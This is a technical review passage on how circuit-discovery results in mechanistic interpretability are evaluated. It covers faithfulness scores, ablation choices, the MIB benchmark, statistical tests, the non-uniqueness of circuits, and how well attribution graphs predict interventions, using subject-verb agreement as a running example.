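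The choice of test words affects the choice of starting layer. Testing on new words guards against a circuit that works only for the nouns in the original data. But even a good circuit may lack the early-layer features for a new noun, and ablating those features could remove the information about whether the noun is singular or plural. Starting the circuit at layer 2 avoids this problem, but it leaves the first two layers intact, so the score doesn't test whether the circuit can do their work.

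### How much depends on error nodes?

Marks and colleagues also tested their circuits without error nodes. Removing the errors for the attention and MLP outputs did moderate damage. Removing the errors for the residual stream severely disrupted the model and limited its performance, no matter how many features were added.

The difference makes sense because each layer passes everything to the next through the residual stream. Ablating an MLP's error removes part of that MLP's contribution, while ablating the residual stream's error removes whatever the dictionary missed from all earlier layers, and does so again at each layer.

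The good scores of feature circuits depend partly on error vectors that nobody can interpret. These vectors may not contain the subject's number, since removing them could hurt performance only because later layers work badly when part of their usual input is missing. Marks and colleagues also destroyed the model's performance by ablating a few nodes while leaving every error vector in place, so the error vectors seem to be needed for the task but not enough to perform it.

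When Arora and colleagues repeated the agreement tests on Llama 3.1 8B, they followed the same rule and included an error node in a circuit whenever its score was high enough. This keeps the comparison with the earlier work fair, but their curves for SAE features also include unreadable nodes as a result.

### Small changes to the test

Most of these worries predate the current methods. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) compared how seven earlier papers intervened on their models and found that no two used the same procedure. They then retested several published circuits, mainly the one Wang and colleagues found for indirect object identification in GPT-2 small.

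The original test ablated nodes with their means at specific token positions, and the circuit recovered 87% of the model's logit difference. Miller and colleagues changed one detail at a time:

- Ablating edges instead of nodes raised the score substantially.
- Swapping in activations from other prompts, instead of means, tended to lower it.
- Ablating at every token position also lowered it.
- Calculating the means from more prompts raised it.

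Wang and colleagues described their circuit in terms of edges and positions, so a test that accounts for both matches their claim most closely. The median score on that test was well over 100%, meaning that the circuit usually favoured the right name more strongly than the whole model does. If Wang and colleagues had seen such a score, they might have looked for missing parts that weaken this preference.

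The score also depended on whether the logit differences were averaged before or after dividing the circuit's by the model's. Suppose the model's logit difference is 4 on one sentence and 0.1 on another, and the circuit's is 3 and 1. Averaging first gives 2/2.05, or 98%. Dividing first gives 75% and 1,000%, which average about 538%. In the real data, some individual prompts scored in the tens of thousands of percent. Scores for the middle half of the prompts spanned up to 50 percentage points, so the circuit matched the model fairly well on average but not on many single sentences.

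Miller and colleagues argue that no ablation method is correct in general, because the method helps define the task. Their clearest example is a tiny transformer compiled from a program rather than trained, so its true circuit is known. At each position, the model outputs the fraction of characters so far that are "x". One connection carries only information about position. Replacing its value with the value from another input leaves that information unchanged, so the connection looks unnecessary. Zero ablation removes the information, which makes the connection look essential.

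Earlier researchers had counted this connection as part of the true circuit while searching with swapped inputs, and their algorithms seemed to fail. When Miller and colleagues used the same kind of ablation to define the circuit and to search for it, and worked with edges throughout, all three algorithms recovered it perfectly.

For agreement, the better test also depends on how the task is defined. Zero ablation is better if "choosing the verb" includes recognising that a verb comes next, while a mean or a swap is better if it means only choosing between "is" and "are". Either choice is defensible, but the scores measure different things.

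### A common benchmark

The *Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark* (MIB; Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) fixes many of these choices to try to make scores comparable. It assigns each prompt a partner prompt, and the standard evaluation replaces all activations outside the circuit with those from the partner. A private test set stops researchers from tuning their methods to the answers. One half of the benchmark covers circuits, with tasks on indirect object identification, arithmetic and two kinds of multiple-choice question.

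Mueller and colleagues point out that people use faithfulness for two different aims. Some want the parts that help the model succeed, and others want every part that matters, including those that hurt. The benchmark therefore has two measures. Both use the same ratio as Marks and colleagues, calculated at ten circuit sizes from 0.1% to 100% of the model's edges:

CPR = ∫ f(C_k) dk

CMD = ∫ |1 − f(C_k)| dk

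Here f(C_k) is the faithfulness of a circuit with a share *k* of the edges. A higher circuit performance ratio (CPR) is better, while the ideal circuit-model distance (CMD) is 0. If a circuit has a faithfulness of 1.4 because it omits nodes that favour the wrong answer, the excess over 1 raises its CPR but counts as an error of 0.4 in its CMD.

The benchmark also includes a model trained to use a known circuit for indirect object identification. For this model, the score (AUROC) measures how well a method ranks the true edges above the others. A perfect ranking scores 1, and a random ranking scores about 0.5.

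| Method | CMD, GPT-2 small | CMD, Qwen-2.5 0.5B | Recovery of the known circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.44 |
| Exact patching of edges | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.28 |
| Attribution patching of edges, means | 0.29 | 0.18 | 0.78 |
| Attribution patching of edges, swapped inputs | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.73 |
| Integrated gradients between inputs, edges | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.71 |
| Integrated gradients between activations, edges | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.81 |
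| Integrated gradients between inputs or activations, nodes | 0.27 | 0.20 | 0.62 |

Integrated gradients between inputs, the variant that Hanna and colleagues used, did best on average across all tasks and both measures. The variant that Marks and colleagues used was competitive on CMD but takes longer to run. Circuits of whole nodes did poorly, partly because the benchmark counts all of a node's outgoing edges toward the circuit's size.

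Exact patching did surprisingly badly on Qwen and on the known circuit. This may be partly because it is so slow that Mueller and colleagues ran it on fewer examples. It also measures each edge's effect separately, and those effects may not predict what happens when many edges are removed at once.

The last column is the most relevant to whether a high score means that a method found the right mechanism. Attribution patching with means got a much worse CMD on GPT-2 than the version with swapped inputs, but it recovered the known circuit slightly better. These results come from two different models, and a model trained to contain a particular circuit may be unlike ordinary ones. Still, the comparison suggests that a small CMD doesn't prove that a method has found the true edges.

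CMD also gives little weight to circuits small enough to read. It weights equal ranges of size equally, so circuits with less than 1% of the edges cover only a hundredth of the range. None of the tasks tests grammar, so a method's rank on them may not carry over to agreement.

Researchers have kept improving on these baselines. According to *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), combining several methods worked well, as did filtering out components whose contributions were unstable. Arora and colleagues report that RelP was the best attribution method on the benchmark. In the benchmark's other half, which tests how well methods locate single concepts inside a model, SAE features did no better than ordinary coordinates of the activations.

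### Better than chance, and specific to the task?

A circuit's score is easier to judge when compared with the score of a random circuit of the same size, so Mueller and colleagues include random circuits. Shi and colleagues (2024) went further and developed formal tests for circuits. According to Ameisen and colleagues, the tests check whether a circuit preserves the model's behaviour, whether the behaviour is localised in the circuit, and whether the circuit is minimal. Shi and colleagues applied them to synthetic circuits and to circuits that researchers had discovered in transformers.

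Such a test separates a real difference from noise. Suppose we compare a circuit with the full model on 40 sentences. If the two are equivalent, the circuit should have the higher logit difference on about half of them. If it instead has a lower one on 30 sentences, a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 0.2% of the time, so we can reject equivalence even if the averages look similar.

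Passing would be weaker evidence, because a circuit that scores far too high on half of the sentences and far too low on the rest would pass easily. That's one reason to test several properties. Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) write in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* that many published circuits fail strict tests of both sufficiency and necessity, citing Shi and colleagues among others.

A circuit can also outperform random ones without revealing much about the task. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* tests whether the same units recur across examples of a task, and whether they differ from the units for unrelated tasks. Circuits of whole components recurred across examples, and ablating the recurring components did more damage than ablating a random set of the same size. But these circuits overlapped heavily between tasks, because they consisted largely of the same MLP layers. Circuits of single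 neurons were specific to the task but varied from one example to the next.

A high faithfulness score for agreement could come from components that the model needs for almost anything. Contrastive pairs reduce this risk, since a general-purpose signal is the same on both sentences in a pair and gets no attribution. Even so, a good control would be to ablate the agreement circuit and check that the model can still do an unrelated task.

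### Several circuits can pass the same test

Statistical tests cannot show which of two successful circuits is the real one. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) uses the statistical term "identifiability" for whether the data and the criteria single out one explanation. Its experiments use networks trained on simple logical functions and small enough for a computer to check every candidate explanation.

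The explanations were not unique in any of the ways the paper examined. Several circuits reproduced the same network's behaviour, and one circuit could have several interpretations. Several algorithms also matched the network under intervention, and a single algorithm matched different parts of its activations.

The same problem could easily arise with subject-verb agreement. If either of two attention heads can carry the subject's number, a circuit that includes only the first and one that includes only the second can both get perfect scores, and two researchers could draw opposite conclusions about which head the model relies on.

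Makou and colleagues found much the same thing in real language models, which might have left less freedom than these tiny networks. They studied five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The main task was to continue a repeated sequence, such as producing "D" after "A B C D … A B C". They drew the tokens from four frequency bands, from rare to common, and added a mixed control. For each condition in each model, they searched for a circuit three times with an automatic method that removes edges one by one, which gave 75 circuits.

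Circuits for rare tokens were larger than those for common tokens and had different edges, but these differences may not reflect separate mechanisms. Edges found in only one frequency band also helped on the others, and in all models above 70 million parameters, the edges common to most bands were enough for at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Even repeated searches on the same band produced different circuits that worked equally well.

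A smaller experiment on subject-verb agreement gave similar results. The circuits differed between bands in all five models, but they transferred broadly, and the shared core kept nearly all of the accuracy. To check that their tests could detect a real difference, the researchers also trained small transformers to follow one of two rules depending on a cue. In those models, the method found circuits that differed in function as well as structure.

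Makou and colleagues studied edges between whole heads and MLP layers, so features or token positions could still be specialised in ways they didn't test. But their result weakens arguments based on circuit overlap. In Pythia-70M, the feature circuits for simple sentences share fewer nodes with the circuits for sentences with an intervening phrase, but this alone doesn't show that the model uses a different mechanism. Moving activations or circuits from one construction to another, as Yao and colleagues did in pythia-1b, is better evidence.

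The experiment also shows how a loose test can hide the problem. Suppose a search selects one of a head's 50 outgoing edges. Many evaluations then keep all 50, because they count the whole head as part of the circuit. Makou and colleagues found that this inflated accuracy by up to 85 percentage points compared with keeping only the selected edges. They recommend repeating the search and keeping the edges that appear in most runs. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) analyzes the same instability statistically, as a problem of variance.

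### Attribution graphs under perturbation

The edges of an attribution graph are exact for the local replacement model, but they may not describe the original model. Ameisen and colleagues checked this in two ways.

In one experiment, researchers ablated every feature in the graphs for 20 prompts and recorded how the activations of later features changed in the original model. These changes had a Spearman correlation of 0.72 with the influence that the graph assigned to each pair of features. Spearman correlation compares only the order of the values, so it would be 1 if the pairs with more predicted influence always showed larger effects. Influence also predicted how much an ablation would change the model's output, and did so better than direct edges or activation strength alone.

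The correlation is fairly good evidence that the graphs identify which features affect which. However, influence has no sign, so the researchers had to ignore whether each effect was positive or negative. A graph that wrongly showed a feature supporting plural verbs instead of opposing them could produce the same correlation. The experiment also covered interventions over a short range of layers, where part of the agreement follows almost automatically from how the graph is built.

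In the other experiment, they made the same change in both models and compared the responses. One layer after the change, the cosine similarity was about 0.8 (an angle of about 37 degrees) and the normalised squared error was about 0.4. Predicting no response would give an error of 1, so the replacement model is clearly useful at this distance.

For a cosine of 0.8, the lowest possible error is 1 − 0.8² = 0.36. The measured error is close to that, which suggests that most of it comes from the direction of the response and little from its size. (This is rough, because both figures are averages.)

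The discrepancies between the local replacement model and the original model grow over later layers. The predicted direction of a change becomes gradually less accurate, while its predicted size can be badly wrong. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the fixed normalisation denominators cause this. When a change makes the residual stream larger, the original model rescales it, but the local replacement model still divides by the old value.

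Transcoders with larger dictionaries gave graphs with better replacement and completeness scores, but those graphs predicted the effects of interventions less well. Errors in the size of the predicted effects grew, and the predicted direction was slightly less accurate.

### Why matching outputs don't guarantee matching mechanisms

The local replacement model reproduces every activation on its prompt exactly, but it responds differently from the original model to a small change because the added error terms are constants.

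Suppose an MLP layer adds 5 units in the direction that favours plural verbs, and the transcoder reproduces 4 of them. The replacement model adds a constant of 1 to make up the difference. Suppressing the plural-subject feature then lowers the real layer's output from 5 to 1, but lowers the transcoder's only from 4 to 2. The constant stays at 1, so the replacement model gives 3. It matched the real layer exactly before the intervention but predicted only half of the intervention's effect.

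Ameisen and colleagues compare this to a Taylor approximation, which equals a function at one point and diverges from it elsewhere. Even a transcoder with no error on its training data could have learned a different function that happens to give the same outputs on those inputs.

### Choosing the best layers

Experiments on individual graphs often look more successful than these averages, probably in part because the researchers usually tried interventions over several ranges of layers and reported the one with the largest effect.

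They had a reason to search over ranges. Their method holds the MLP outputs fixed within the chosen range, so ending it too late blocks steps through which a feature works, while ending it too early leaves out part of what the feature writes. In the graph for the acronym example, features for "Analytics" act mainly through features in layer 13 and beyond. This gives a testable prediction that the effect should level off before layer 13 and shrink if the range extends further.

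The largest of several effects will usually overstate the typical one, and testing several times gives an irrelevant feature more chances to look important. Researchers can also choose the strength of the intervention. Setting the "say _A" feature to −1 times its activation had little effect on the acronym, while setting it to −5 times had a clear effect. A fairer test would fix the layers and strength in advance, or run the same search on unrelated features and compare the best results, as Birardi and Paulo did with random features.

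If the chosen range of layers ends at the layer where a later feature takes its input, the direct effect on that feature is guaranteed to match the graph, so only effects further along the path count as evidence.

### Graphs as a source of hypotheses

Ameisen and colleagues defend attribution graphs as a tool for generating hypotheses. On this view, researchers use a graph to form short claims, such as "feature A activates feature B, which makes this token more likely", and then test each one by intervening in the original model. A claim that passes a sound test holds even if most of the graph is wrong. The correlation of 0.72 then only indicates how often such claims are likely to pass.

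This defence is reasonable, and it fits how scientists use imperfect models elsewhere. But a few confirmed steps don't show that the rest of the graph is right, and they can't reveal a mechanism that the graph never suggested. The defence also means that high completeness and replacement scores no longer count as evidence about the original model, only as a measure of how much material the graph offers for making hypotheses.

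The tests are also coarser than the graphs. Ameisen and colleagues mostly changed whole groups of features and checked whether other groups and the output moved in the expected direction. They acknowledge that an ideal graph would predict how changing any feature at any layer would affect any other. To judge how useful the graphs are for generating hypotheses, we'd also need to know how many of those hypotheses failed, and we can't learn that from a collection of successful case studies.
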